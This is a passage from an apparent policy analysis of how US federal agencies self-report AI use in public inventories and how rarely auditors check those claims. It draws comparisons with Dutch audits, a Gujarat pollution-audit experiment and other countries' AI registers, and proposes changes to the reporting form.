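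Rojas works in IT and seems to have had security and network tools in mind, so his remark does not prove that any of the department's inventory entries is false. But cuts can affect reviewers of benefit files as easily as reviewers of network alerts, and agencies often cite staff shortages as their reason for buying AI. One Agriculture entry quoted by Das and colleagues describes staff as "overburdened by manual document handling".

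In a hypothetical office, ten reviewers each work seven hours a day and together check 400 AI-prepared files, which gives them 10.5 minutes per file. If cuts leave four reviewers and the AI doubles the number of files, they have 2.1 minutes. The agency could still report that a human reviews every output, and it would not need to change its inventory entry.

Records of how often staff override the AI would be useful but would need careful interpretation. If reviewers change 1% of outputs, the tool may be very good or the reviewers may have stopped checking. Office rules can also lower the rate. In the Avola workshops, a participant from a civil society group suggested that caseworkers might be short of time and might have to justify to quality-assurance staff any departure from the tool's recommendation. A tired caseworker will agree with the tool more often if disagreeing requires a written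 report instead of one click.

The VA inspector general's team itself used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and documents. It wrote that it had confirmed the output against the source material, edited the report and taken full responsibility for the content. This too is a self-report, but it states the task, the check and who is responsible for the result, which is more than most inventory entries include.

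### The evidence left for auditors

An auditor testing a claim of human review would look for what the AI produced, what the official did with it and how long that took. How much of this evidence survives depends partly on federal records law. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), issued on August 21, covers prompts, outputs, data, audit trails and software. Using AI does not by itself create a federal record. Each agency has the main responsibility for deciding, based on the circumstances, whether one exists.

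*Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports that agencies should keep AI material if they rely on it in making decisions, use it for official business, circulate it or put it into an agency system. They should also keep code and models written by or for the agency. They need not keep commercial products like ChatGPT that they have not significantly modified, or material that an employee generates for personal convenience, such as unused query results and private meeting notes.

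This works fairly well for the sorting tool. Each application's place in the queue goes into an agency system and affects how staff handle the case, so the agency should keep a record of it. An inspector general could later use these records to compare handwritten and typed applications.

For chatbots, the rule removes much of the evidence of error. Suppose an official asks a chatbot 100 questions and gets 20 wrong answers. She spots 15 of them, throws them away and uses the remaining 85, five of which are wrong. An auditor working from the retained records would find an error rate of about 6%, although the chatbot's real rate was 20%. The auditor would also find no sign that the official had rejected any answers, and so could not tell a careful reviewer from a careless one.

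The five errors that are kept are the ones that could do harm, which is the right priority. But keeping them would help only if the auditor could tell which records came from AI, and at VA nobody can. Repeating the official's questions may not work either, because the vendor may have replaced the model and the agency had no duty to keep the old one.

The guidance is sensible as records policy. Government-wide deals for AI products had more than 3.4 million users in May 2026, and storing every discarded draft would make the important records hard to find. Most agencies could not store a vendor's model. But the guidance covers only records law, not how agencies govern AI, so it does not fill the gaps in OMB's form. An agency that wants to know how often its chatbot is wrong will have to collect rejected answers, at least from a sample of staff, before staff delete them.

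## How often outsiders check, and what overseers do with unchecked reports

An agency could keep every record an auditor needs and still never be audited. Four groups might check what it reports about its AI: reviewers inside the agency, its inspector general, the national audit office (GAO in the United States), and researchers and reporters. Internal reviewers work for the agency, so only the other three provide an outside check. Researchers and reporters are independent but usually see only what the agency publishes.

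### Reviewers inside the agency

OMB requires an independent review of each high-impact use, but the review may be internal. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an online guide that groups agencies' differently worded answers into common categories, shows that agencies had finished few of these reviews.

| Answer on independent review | High-impact uses |
|---|---|
| Completed | 37 |
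| In progress | 90 |
| No answer | 318 |

The number of blanks overstates noncompliance, because agencies had to answer only for the 227 or so high-impact uses in full operation. Around 218 of the blanks broke no rule, and VA accounts for about 94 of the rest. Agencies had completed a review for roughly 16% of the uses that needed one, or 28% excluding VA.

Even if VA reported a finished review for all 90 uses it updated in April, the overall share would have reached only about 57%, not counting updates from other agencies. The question is also multiple choice, so the answers don't show who did the review or what the reviewer concluded.

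NASA had still not completed the review of its only high-impact use when it updated its inventory in April. The Department of Energy's one known waiver exempted the document search tool at Los Alamos from independent review. In an answer quoted by FedScoop, the department said its chief AI officer had waived the practice and told OMB, but it gave no reason. Los Alamos is a nuclear weapons laboratory, so secrecy may be the explanation.

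An agency can also suspend its internal reviews or cut the staff who do them. The IRS began sending new AI uses through a central review in 2024, but suspended the review in March 2025 because federal guidance was changing. According to GAO, this left each business unit to oversee its own AI. During the suspension, the IRS also stopped checking the quality of inventory entries because the team responsible had lost more than three quarters of its staff. In February 2026, the IRS brought back a panel of tax professionals, data scientists and lawyers to review high-impact uses.

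### What auditors have published since 2023

The count below gives a rough idea of how often inspectors general and GAO audit AI. It covers reports published from January 2023 to October 2026 on a civilian agency's AI, its AI reporting, the federal rules for AI, or a service that an agency credits partly to AI. It leaves out reports solely about the Department of Defense, which does not file an AI inventory. The count is based on the auditors' own publications and trade press coverage, not a search of every inspector general's website, so the actual number may be higher.

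| What the auditors examined | GAO | Inspectors general | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal rules on AI | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Inventories, compliance and internal controls | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Results of a service that uses AI | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| The accuracy of an AI system | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 8 | 17 |

GAO published its two reports on rules in September 2025 and March 2026. In the second, it found that OMB's guidance does not fully address privacy risks, and MeriTalk reported that OMB had no comment on GAO's recommendations. GAO's other seven reports cover the 2022 inventories, Homeland Security's use of AI for cybersecurity, a contractor that verifies taxpayers' identities, generative AI, the IRS, AI purchases and the SBA.

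Inspectors general wrote six reports on compliance and controls. TIGTA's *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated* (2024) covers the IRS. VA's inspector general published two reports on chatbots, and SBA's inspector general published an advisory on a fraud-detection pilot. SBA disputed the pilot's risk label.

In early 2025, the inspector general for Homeland Security praised the department's new AI posts and working groups but found 20 areas that needed work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025). Biometric Update reported that the department had no formal process for identifying, reviewing and validating the data in the AI reports it must produce. A legislator reading those reports would have had no reason to suspect that this process was missing.

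The sixth is the USDA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026). The Department of Agriculture had listed 82 AI uses in operation for 2024, and 73 of them had started without the security approval that its own rules require. The inspectors also picked eight uses whose descriptions suggested a high impact and asked for the review behind each risk label. The department had not performed or documented these reviews as required. Because the inspectors chose the eight by judgment, the result can't be projected onto the other 74, but these were the uses where a review mattered most.

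The two reports on results, TIGTA's on the IRS models that choose tax returns and the Social Security inspector general's on telephone figures, did not test the AI. The VA inspector general came closest to examining the AI's outputs, but took its error rate from an outside study.

None of the 17 reports appears to contain an error rate that auditors measured themselves, though GAO's older work on individual IRS systems, which included recommendations on their effectiveness, may hold some exceptions. The rules probably explain this. OMB's memo gives auditors duties and deadlines to check, but agencies do not have to set a target for accuracy or savings. An auditor who wants to test performance must first decide what counts as good, as Canada's Auditor General did before calling tax agents.

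### Seventeen reports and 3,611 entries

The 17 reports cover about two dozen systems in detail: nine civilian purchases, eight uses at the Department of Agriculture, two VA chatbots, at least two IRS models, and one system each in the reviews of Homeland Security's cybersecurity, the IRS identity contractor and SBA's pilot. That equals about 0.7% of the 3,611 entries in the 2025 inventory, though some of these systems were never listed there.

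At this pace of roughly six systems a year, auditors would need more than 500 years to look once at every current entry. That figure includes systems that don't need an audit, such as email sorters, but checking only the 227 or so high-impact uses in full operation would still take about 36 years. An official who fills in the form can reasonably expect that no auditor will ever check it against the system.

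Audits also take a long time. GAO worked on its IRS review from April 2024 to March 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), which examined 13 purchases and 44 contracts and agreements, took 18 months. The Agriculture inspectors finished their fieldwork in about eight months, but by the time they published their findings on the 2024 inventory, the department had already gathered the next one.

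### Inspectors general since January 2025

On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including those at Agriculture, VA and SBA, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. In September, a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. In October, OMB, which also collects the AI inventories, withheld money from the council that supports inspectors general, and the website where many of them publish reports went offline for a time.

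Inspectors general still published audits after the dismissals. Seven of the reports in the tally date from then, and the four that came from Agriculture, VA and SBA are all critical. Career auditors, who stayed, do most of the work in these offices. But published reports don't show which audits an office decided not to start, and an inspector general who has watched colleagues lose their jobs has a reason to avoid the president's favoured projects, which include faster adoption of AI.

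### The Dutch survey and the audits that followed

The Netherlands Court of Audit, called the Algemene Rekenkamer in Dutch, tried to cover most of a national government at once. For Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), it asked 70 organisations to list the AI systems they were using or had tried in the past five years. All of them replied, and they named 433 systems, of which 120 were in use, 167 were running experiments and 141 had ended. (The status of the other five was unknown.)

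The organisations said they had made no risk assessment for 28% of the systems and did not know whether they had made one for another 26%. For 35% of the systems in use, they did not know whether the AI met expectations. Only 22 of the 433 systems were in the government's public algorithm register, although registration was not yet compulsory for most of them.

The auditors wrote that these findings rest on self-reporting and that they had not checked whether the answers were correct or complete. Organisations have little reason to claim falsely that they skipped a risk assessment, so the 54% figure is probably not too high. The count of 30 high-risk systems is probably too low. In the Netherlands Court of Audit's English summary, *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024), vice-president Ewout Irrgang pointed out that organisations assess their own risks and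 have an incentive to choose the lowest category, because the EU's strictest requirements then do not apply. The organisations also reported that 82 of the 141 discontinued systems had performed as expected or better, and most of those can no longer be tested.

Privacy-Web (2025) reports that the Dutch cabinet accepted part of the criticism in August 2025, acknowledging that too few systems were in the register, which left high-risk uses without adequate oversight.

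In its annual audits for 2025, the Court of Audit went further and examined individual systems. Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS* (2026) covers the risk profiles that Dutch Customs uses to choose shipments for inspection. Staff write these profiles as fairly simple rules that do not learn from data, so US agencies would not have to list them as AI. Hundreds of them are used to detect military goods and civilian goods with military uses.

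The auditors traced a few of these profiles through to their results. Some had produced one hit or none in 2024. Another was set up incorrectly, which made all but one of its hits invalid, and the one valid hit led to nothing. A further profile had 31 hits, some of which Customs said were justified. Customs evaluated its profiles mainly by counting hits and inspections, not by looking at what inspectors had found. The auditors concluded that Customs could not show how effective the profiles were.

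The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, on the justice ministry, includes a similar test of iTrechter, software that Dutch police use to search number-plate camera data for suspicious patterns. The auditors checked 48 risks and found that the police controlled most of them fully or partly. A prosecutor must approve each profile, for example, and no profile may run for more than a year. But the highway team the auditors studied did not track what its hits led to, so nobody could say how many had been useful. The police had also never carried out the legally required data protection assessment.

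In the 2024 survey, an organisation could have truthfully described either system as in use, with regular evaluations or prior approval. Finding the misconfigured profile required opening the settings, which the Court of Audit did for only a few of the profiles.

### Researchers and reporters

Researchers and journalists read far more entries than auditors do. Besides the work by Das and colleagues and by FedScoop, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) published a survey of the first 29 inventories that agencies posted for 2025, which listed 2,987 active uses in total.

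Most of this work compares an agency's statements with each other. It can show that an answer changed, that a field is blank or that two offices labelled the same tool differently. Outsiders rarely get the system itself, as ProPublica did with VA's contract-flagging tool. Reporters cannot compel an agency to hand over test results, and the 24 entries that AI Analytics lists as withheld contain almost nothing they could ask about.

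### What overseers do with the lists

With so few checks, overseers mostly rely on what agencies wrote, including when they choose which systems to examine. GAO searched agencies' public inventories, OMB's combined list and news reports for purchases to study. It picked Homeland Security and VA partly because they had many high-impact systems. A department that applies that label honestly is therefore more likely to be audited. Only one case in GAO's sample is described as missing from the public inventory, and GAO learned of it because the agency's leaders suggested it.

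Auditors can partly avoid this problem. The Agriculture inspectors ignored the department's labels and chose their eight uses from the descriptions. GAO's IRS team looked for missing systems by interviewing officials and reading documents, and found several tools that criminal investigators use to gather information online. But both approaches require access to the agency.

The lists also lead overseers to count entries. GAO's 2025 review measured the spread of AI by the number of entries, which rose from 571 to 1,110 in a year at 11 agencies. Brookings calculated the share of each agency's entries that supports a particular kind of work, such as health care, which accounts for 45% of VA's. Such figures depend on what each agency counts as one system. Dutch Customs publicly presents its hundreds of profiles for strategic goods as a single algorithm. The IRS had one entry for a model that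 it built to choose tax returns for research and then extended to enforcement audits in two other units. GAO wanted separate entries because each use has its own risks and benefits, but the IRS disagreed because all three have a similar goal. Depending on the approach, the model adds one or three entries to a total that legislators may read as progress.

A completed field can also reassure people more than it should. The Agriculture inspectors warned that relying on self-reporting creates "a false sense of security". Their scorecard marked the department as compliant with the duty to publish a yearly inventory, but they concluded in the same report that nobody could verify that the inventory was complete or accurate. Both findings are correct, because the duty is only to publish. A committee aide who sees only the scorecard will learn that the department complied, but not that its inventory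 can't be verified.

Das and colleagues found that in many entries the Justice Department answered every safeguard question with the same stock sentence about governance practices. A count of blank fields would miss these entries. Reporters and overseers tend to pursue agencies that leave a field empty or admit that work is unfinished, and an agency can avoid that attention by writing a sentence that commits it to nothing.

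Outsiders spend much of their effort working out what happened to a system before they can ask whether it is any good. Das and colleagues had to match entries by their titles, and AI Analytics had to translate the agencies' vocabulary. The date on which a system enters the inventory may also be long after work on it began. The IRS started work in November 2022 on a tool that looks for employees who might misuse agency systems, but added it to its internal inventory in June 2025, more than two and a half years later.

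### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists have long argued about whether a legislature needs to check agencies systematically. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two methods. In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative to find and deter violations. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy.

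McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress seems to neglect oversight only because it prefers alarms, raised by people outside Congress, to patrols, its own routine checks. In their view, patrols use up legislators' time on activities that harm nobody, while alarms direct them to cases that voters care about and leave the work of watching to others. They also thought alarms often work better, since a patrol sees only a sample and can miss violations that the people affected would notice.

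The AI inventory fits the alarm model, since OMB has agencies publish a list and leaves the public to react. The argument for alarms depends on the people affected knowing that something has gone wrong and being able to trace it to the agency's decision. That holds for Mobile Fortify, because people can see an officer scanning them with a phone. But an applicant whom the invented sorting tool puts in the slow queue notices only a long wait, and a veteran can't tell whether a chatbot left a drug out of a medical note.

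Oversight that relies on outside complaints will therefore concentrate on visible uses of AI, especially in law enforcement, and miss triage and scoring tools that people don't see. An advocacy group could complain on applicants' behalf if it knew which tools to ask about, and the inventory helps identify them.

Auditors could patrol these quiet systems, but some of that effort would be wasted unless they could skip the harmless entries, which make up most of the 3,611. The obvious way to do that is to use the risk labels, but the agencies under inspection choose those labels. Patrols and alarms also overlap in practice, because GAO often starts a review when a legislator asks for one. Two members of the House requested the IRS review, and two senators requested the one on purchases. Legislators' interests depend partly on which alarms have reached them.

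### What flawed reports have led to

Reports can be useful even when they are inaccurate. SBA's missing inventory led to two bills within weeks. The *Small Business Administration Artificial Intelligence Adoption Reporting Act of 2026*, which Representative Hillary Scholten introduced in the House on the day GAO published its audit, would require SBA to carry out GAO's recommendations. SBA would have 45 days to send Congress a plan for disclosing its AI uses, including who collects and publishes the entries and how the agency documents its decisions.

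FedScoop's *House lawmakers seek more AI transparency from the SBA* describes the second bill, which has a Republican and a Democratic sponsor and passed the House Small Business Committee unanimously. It would require the SBA to report to Congress every year on its use of AI, including the benefits, risks and related issues. Brad Finstad, one of the sponsors, said the aim was to learn whether these uses "are helping the SBA better fulfill its mission".

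Both bills respond to a real failure, and a yearly report to Congress would be harder to forget than a web page. But SBA would write the report itself, and neither the text of Scholten's bill nor FedScoop's account of the other bill mentions an outside check on its claims.

Inventory entries have also started public arguments that would not otherwise have happened. The disputes over ELITE and Mobile Fortify, for example, drew on Homeland Security's own inventory.

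Inventories can also help an agency manage itself. In the IRS's internal list, GAO found at least six tools, from different vendors and in five business units, that extract data from paper tax forms. It also found two models, in separate units, that analyse the same tax form for possible audit issues. Officials in charge of one of these models said they might have built on the other if they had known about it sooner. The list had faults in 62 entries, and more than a quarter of its 126 uses had no stated benefit, but the descriptions were good enough to reveal the overlap. The IRS later retired two of the six form readers, but Treasury had paused its modernisation work by then, so GAO's findings may not have been the reason.

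GAO reported in June 2025 that the IRS's AI inventory omitted the AI that ID.me, a contractor, uses to verify taxpayers' identities. The IRS then began adding two entries for it. Officials in charge of the contract said they had not known that ID.me was using AI, so the agency learned something about its own systems because it had to keep an inventory and GAO checked it.

### The agencies' objections

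Agencies object to more checking because of the work involved. IRS quality reviewers have to meet the team behind each entry, and most of the staff who did this had left. Officials told GAO that they would rather receive an entry with only a name, a contact and a business unit than no entry. This is sensible for an understaffed office, since an auditor can follow up a bare entry but not a missing one. GAO suggested a less laborious safeguard, making the key fields compulsory when a team first submits the form. Dutch organisations also named the growing burden of accountability as an obstacle to using AI, alongside shortages of expertise and staff.

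The burden is easiest to justify for systems that affect people's rights. If a review takes 40 staff hours, reviewing all 3,611 entries would take about 144,000 hours, or around 80 people working for a year. Reviewing the 227 high-impact uses in full operation would take about five. (The 40 hours are an assumption, and a real test of accuracy would take longer.)

Police and tax investigators have a stronger case for secrecy. IRS criminal investigators said they might have left tools out of the inventory because listing them would reveal information to people outside law enforcement. A fraudster who knows what a model looks for can evade detection. The IRS had marked 65 of the 126 AI uses on its internal list as sensitive or as research that it need not publish.

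But this argument applies only to publishing the details, since auditors can see them without making them public. GAO worked from the internal list and proposed that investigators enter a general description of sensitive tools there and keep a separate, more detailed inventory of them. The Dutch auditors kept the contents of the Customs profiles confidential but still told parliament that one of them was set up wrongly. OMB already has a similar rule for waivers. An agency that waives safeguards for uses it withholds from the public must still publish the number of such uses and how many safeguards it waived for each.

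The last objection is that checking slows adoption. The White House wants agencies to remove red tape, and the Inquirer reported that its AI action plan urges them to "Build, Baby, Build!" In August 2025 Treasury's chief information officer told all the department's IT organisations to start using approved AI tools immediately. If a tool works, delaying it means losing its benefits in the meantime.

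The Agriculture inspectors attributed what they found to the department putting AI adoption ahead of controls. They said security and privacy protections are harder and more expensive to add after launch. The inspectors documented missing paperwork and approvals, not a breach, so they did not show that the haste had caused any harm yet.

The objection about speed is more convincing when applied to the audits themselves. GAO's IRS report came out nine months after the date of the inventory it examined, and by then the agency had retired at least four of the tools the report discusses. An auditor who takes two years to assess a chatbot will probably find that the vendor has replaced it. Findings about procedures last longer, which may be another reason auditors favour them. To test a tool's performance before it is replaced, an auditor would need the agency to have collected measurements before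 the audit began.

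## How to make a disclosure mandate checkable

Agencies have little reason to collect measurements for an audit that will probably never happen. Economists have studied a similar problem among people and companies that must report their own offences. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added the option of confessing to a model in which the authorities catch only some offenders. They found two advantages: the authorities do not have to spend money detecting people who report themselves, and those people face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

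Offenders will confess only if confessing costs less on average than hiding the offence. A company with a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine loses $100 on average by staying silent, so it would rather report the offence and pay $90. It would keep quiet if reporting cost $500, and would have no reason to avoid the offence if reporting were free.

### What honesty costs an agency

An agency makes a similar choice when it fills in its AI inventory. Honest reporting is the cheaper option if:

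chance that someone finds the false or missing answer × cost to the agency when they do > burden the agency avoids

Suppose the invented disability agency needs 400 staff hours a year to test and monitor its sorting tool properly, but could report on the form that it has done this work without doing it. The table gives the smallest penalty, in staff hours, that would outweigh the 400 hours. The first two rows assume that auditors continue at their recent pace of about six systems a year and choose them at random.

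| What auditors check | Chance of a check each year | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| Six of all 3,611 entries | 0.17% | About 240,000 hours |
| Six of the 227 high-impact uses in full operation | 2.6% | About 15,000 hours |
| One in five high-impact uses | 20% | 2,000 hours |

If the penalty were a three-month suspension and the tool really saved 40,000 staff hours a year, the agency would lose 10,000 hours. That loss is enough to keep the agency honest only in the last row. The threat is also weakest where overseers need it most, because an agency loses no staff hours by suspending a tool that saves none.

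Officials do not actually make this calculation, and neglect seems to explain cases such as SBA's missing inventories. But a real chance of being checked also gives a careless office a reason to write procedures and keep its records.

The current US rules discourage honest reporting, because the high-impact label brings extra work and scrutiny while an agency can claim an exemption in a sentence. Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning suggests treating agencies more leniently when they report a gap themselves than when an auditor finds it. For example, if an agency admits that it has not finished testing a tool, OMB could set a fixed, public deadline for finishing. If an inspector general finds the gap first, OMB could suspend the tool at once. The leniency would need limits, or agencies would launch untested systems and report the gap later.

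### What can take the place of a fine

Fining a public body mostly moves money from one government account to another, and the office that filled in the form may never notice the fine. The EU's AI Act lets each member state decide whether and to what extent public bodies can be fined.

Suspension is closer to a real penalty, and OMB already tells agencies to stop using high-impact systems that lack the required safeguards. But the agency usually decides whether its own system falls short. Suspension can also hurt the public. If the sorting tool works, suspending it will make disability applicants wait longer.

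Congress could forbid agencies to pay for a high-impact system that is in neither the public nor the nonpublic part of the inventory. This would be narrower than a general budget cut, which would hurt the same applicants. The rule would give vendors a reason to ask whether the agency had listed their product. It would do less about systems that agencies build themselves, though it could apply to their running costs.

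Publishing the findings is the least expensive penalty. In its December 2023 audit, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, including OMB. FedScoop reported that the next round of inventories was generally better and credited the Biden administration's efforts to improve the process. The audit may have helped too, but nobody can separate the two effects. Publicity had little effect on SBA, which published its first inventory more than two years after the audit. It probably works best on agencies that are already trying to comply.

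### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence that outside checks change what people report comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Heavily polluting plants there had to submit a yearly audit with pollution readings, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the readings.

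With the state's pollution regulator, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system with four changes:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees;
- engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks;
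- in the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new system cut these false reports by 80%, to about 6% of audits. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from hiring better auditors. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

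The internal reviewer of a US agency's AI has much the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors. A similar reform would choose reviewers at random from a pool at other agencies, pay them centrally and have a fifth of their tests repeated. This would mean checking about 45 of the 227 high-impact uses in full operation each year, instead of six.

There are three reasons to expect a smaller effect on AI. First, the four changes came as a package, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of random checks, although the researchers have weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself. Second, pollution is easier to check. An engineer can repeat a reading with the same equipment and compare it with a legal limit, whereas OMB sets no maximum error rate and a vendor may have changed the model since the first test. Third, Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity,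 and it reserved its harshest penalties for the worst readings, which is probably why the dirtiest plants cleaned up most. An agency that faces no consequences for poor AI results has less reason to fix the problems that accurate testing finds.

### What national mandates ask for

Registers in most countries do not ask for the information a checker would need. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, compared 8,368 records from registers and other lists covering 72 countries, and sorted the questions into 23 fields. Every list named the system and the organisation responsible for it. Four of the more useful fields were rare:

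| Field | Where a register asks for it |
|---|---|
| How to appeal | United States |
| Risks | United States, Netherlands |
| External evaluation | United States, France |
| Legal basis | France, Netherlands |

The US inventory has 21 of the 23 fields, the most of any, but agencies fill in only 54.9% of them on average. That is still 11 or 12 completed fields per entry, more than twice as many as in Argentina's register, which is complete but has only five fields. Some of the US blanks are probably legitimate, since many questions apply only to high-impact systems. However, the US field for external evaluation probably corresponds to OMB's question about independent review, which an agency's own staff can carry out.

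The mandates also differ in their legal basis and in what they make agencies publish.

| Place | Legal basis | What agencies publish |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Statute, executive order and OMB memo | An entry for each AI use, outside defence and intelligence |
| United Kingdom | Government policy | A record of each tool that deals with the public or significantly influences decisions |
| Netherlands | Not compulsory for most systems in 2024 | An entry for each algorithm, which may be a set of simple rules |
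| Canada | Government policy | Register entries, plus impact assessments for systems used in administrative decisions |
| Australia | Government policy | One statement about the agency's AI as a whole |
| European Union | Regulation, from December 2027 for uses such as public benefits | An entry in an EU database for each high-risk system a public body uses |

The US has the strongest legal basis of the five national mandates, but the statutory duty lapses around February 2028. OMB also cites Trump's 2020 order and its own memo as grounds for the inventory, and a president can withdraw both without Congress. The Federal A.I. Governance and Transparency Act of 2024, the subject of *House Report 118-905*, would have put governance requirements for agencies' AI into statute, but Congress did not pass it. If Congress renews the duty, it could specify the inventory's most important questions in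 the statute, because OMB can currently drop them at will.

The Australian mandate is the easiest to enforce in one respect, because the government publishes a list of the bodies that must comply and anyone can count the missing statements. Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, searched the websites of 173 bodies in November 2025 and found statements from 101. The researchers mention no penalty for the other 72.

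The Australian statements contain little information about particular systems. A typical statement is about 500 words long. All 101 cover compliance with rules, but only 74% cover effects on the public and only 41% define AI. Agencies that deal with vulnerable people often promise that a human makes the final decision, but they don't explain how the review works or how often staff change the outcome, so nobody could check that promise from the statement.

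Australian agencies also leave out systems that follow fixed rules. The tax office, for example, says it does not count rules-based analytics as AI. Pan and colleagues point out that some fixed rules come from data. A vendor could train the disability agency's sorting tool on past applications, turn the result into a checklist and sell that. An Australian agency might then have no duty to disclose it, although the checklist would repeat any unfairness in the old decisions. A definition that took into account where the rules came from would close this gap.

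Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* describes France's 2016 Digital Republic Act as arguably the international gold standard. The act requires agencies to tell people when an algorithm has automated a decision about them, let them appeal to a human and answer public requests for information about the algorithm. Notice improves oversight by complaint because people learn there is a system to complain about. But a law about automated decisions may not cover triage tools.

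The EU database will hold entries on policing and migration in a section that only the authorities can see, which at least gives regulators a list to work from. Canada's second register, due by the end of 2026, will replace a 2025 trial version. Das and colleagues expect it to repeat the US problems unless it has permanent identifiers and a record of changed questions. Canada could still avoid these problems with little work, since it has only one earlier version to link.

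### Finding systems that nobody listed

To find omissions, auditors need a source that the agency did not compile for the inventory.

The simplest such source is a second list. Das and Guha compared national registers with Public Sector Tech Watch, a European Commission collection of government technology projects.

| Country | National register | Commission's list | Confirmed matches |
|---|---|---|---|
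| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 |
| France | 120 | 80 | 17 |
| Netherlands | 1,507 | 168 | 9 |
| United Kingdom | 133 | 135 | 6 |

The 129 unmatched British systems are not necessarily omissions. The two lists use different definitions and cover different bodies, and the researchers counted only matches they could verify. But for each unmatched system, a parliamentary committee could ask the body that runs it about it.

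Two lists can also be used to estimate how many systems are on neither. Biologists count fish this way, by marking one catch and checking how many marked fish are in the next. Suppose one team surveys the disability agency's offices and finds 60 AI systems, while another searches its purchases and finds 40, and 24 systems are on both lists. The survey found 24 of the 40 purchased systems, or 60%. If it found the same share of all systems, the agency has about 100. The teams found 76 between them, so about 24 are on neither list. The estimate works only if the two searches are independent. Both searches will probably miss a tool that an office wants to hide, so the true number is likely to be higher.

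US government purchases are public on SAM.gov and USAspending.gov, but it is hard to find the ones that involve AI. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of AI in military decisions, searched both sites for terms such as "LLM" and "AI agent", but treated its list as conservative because many contracts omitted technical details that were secret or commercially sensitive. GAO's *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026) reports that agencies sought out some AI through new contracts, but that vendors introduced it in other cases. A contract signed for ordinary software may therefore never mention AI. If OMB restored the contract numbers it removed from the inventory, outsiders could match the listed systems to their contracts and concentrate on the remaining contracts.

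Privacy notices are another source. US agencies must publish a notice when they keep records about people that staff can look up by name or number, and they must seek OMB's approval for most forms that the public has to fill in. Das and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Emma Lurie and four co-authors that compared the inventory with the privacy notices and the documents for form approval. Lurie's team found the systems hard to track because they had no permanent identifiers, the documents described them at different levels of detail, and the inventory appears only once a year. For example, the disability agency's notice would cover its files on applicants, but several AI tools might read those files without any change to the notice. But if a notice did mention automated scoring and the inventory had no matching entry, an auditor could ask the agency about the missing entry.

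Anyone can also request records under the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies may not answer. In October 2025, the nonprofit Democracy Forward Foundation sued four agencies, including OMB, saying they had not answered its June and July requests about the use of AI in writing regulations (Sokler, Hecht and colleagues, 2025).

The newest method is to look for AI-written text in government publications. For *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026), Atkinson and O'Bryan ran 3,068 public documents from ten US and Chinese government sources through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. The detector flagged almost nothing from 2021, before chatbots were common. By 2026, four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI writing. The average share of flagged text was 5% for the US sources and 7% for the Chinese ones. It was 10% for *Military Review*, a US Army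 journal. The White House science office's releases and a sample of Federal Register notices about AI showed no sign of AI writing.

This method works for the Department of Defense, which does not have to file an inventory, and it needs no cooperation from the agency. But detectors make mistakes, people can evade them, and they cannot distinguish drafting from editing. Pangram also helped to fund the study. A flagged essay in *Military Review* may show only that its author used a chatbot at home. The method also detects the use of writing tools, which civilian agencies already report collectively, but would not detect a system that scores benefit applications. It is most useful as a rough check on claims about adoption. If an agency said that most of its staff used AI to draft reports, but the reports showed no trace of it, a committee could ask for the usage logs.

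### Changes to the form

Permanent identifiers would take almost no work, since OMB only needs to stop agencies from deleting that column. Das and colleagues also propose linking renamed, merged or split entries, logging changes to the questions, and keeping old answers and retired systems visible. These changes wouldn't make the entries true, but they would let a reporter spend an afternoon asking why an answer changed, instead of weeks working out whether two entries describe the same system.

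Das and colleagues also want the public file to show whether an answer is blank because the agency broke the rules, an update is still to come, the question no longer applies, or the answer is withheld by law. OMB could do this with a short list of reasons to choose from. With such a list, readers in January 2026 could have seen that VA owed answers for its high-impact systems.

Explaining changes to risk labels would also take little time. Das and colleagues traced 57 moves into or out of the top category between 2024 and 2025. At two hours each, explaining them would have taken about 114 hours across the government. The researchers propose that each entry state the old and new labels, the office responsible, the evidence, and whether the system, the rules or only the record had changed.

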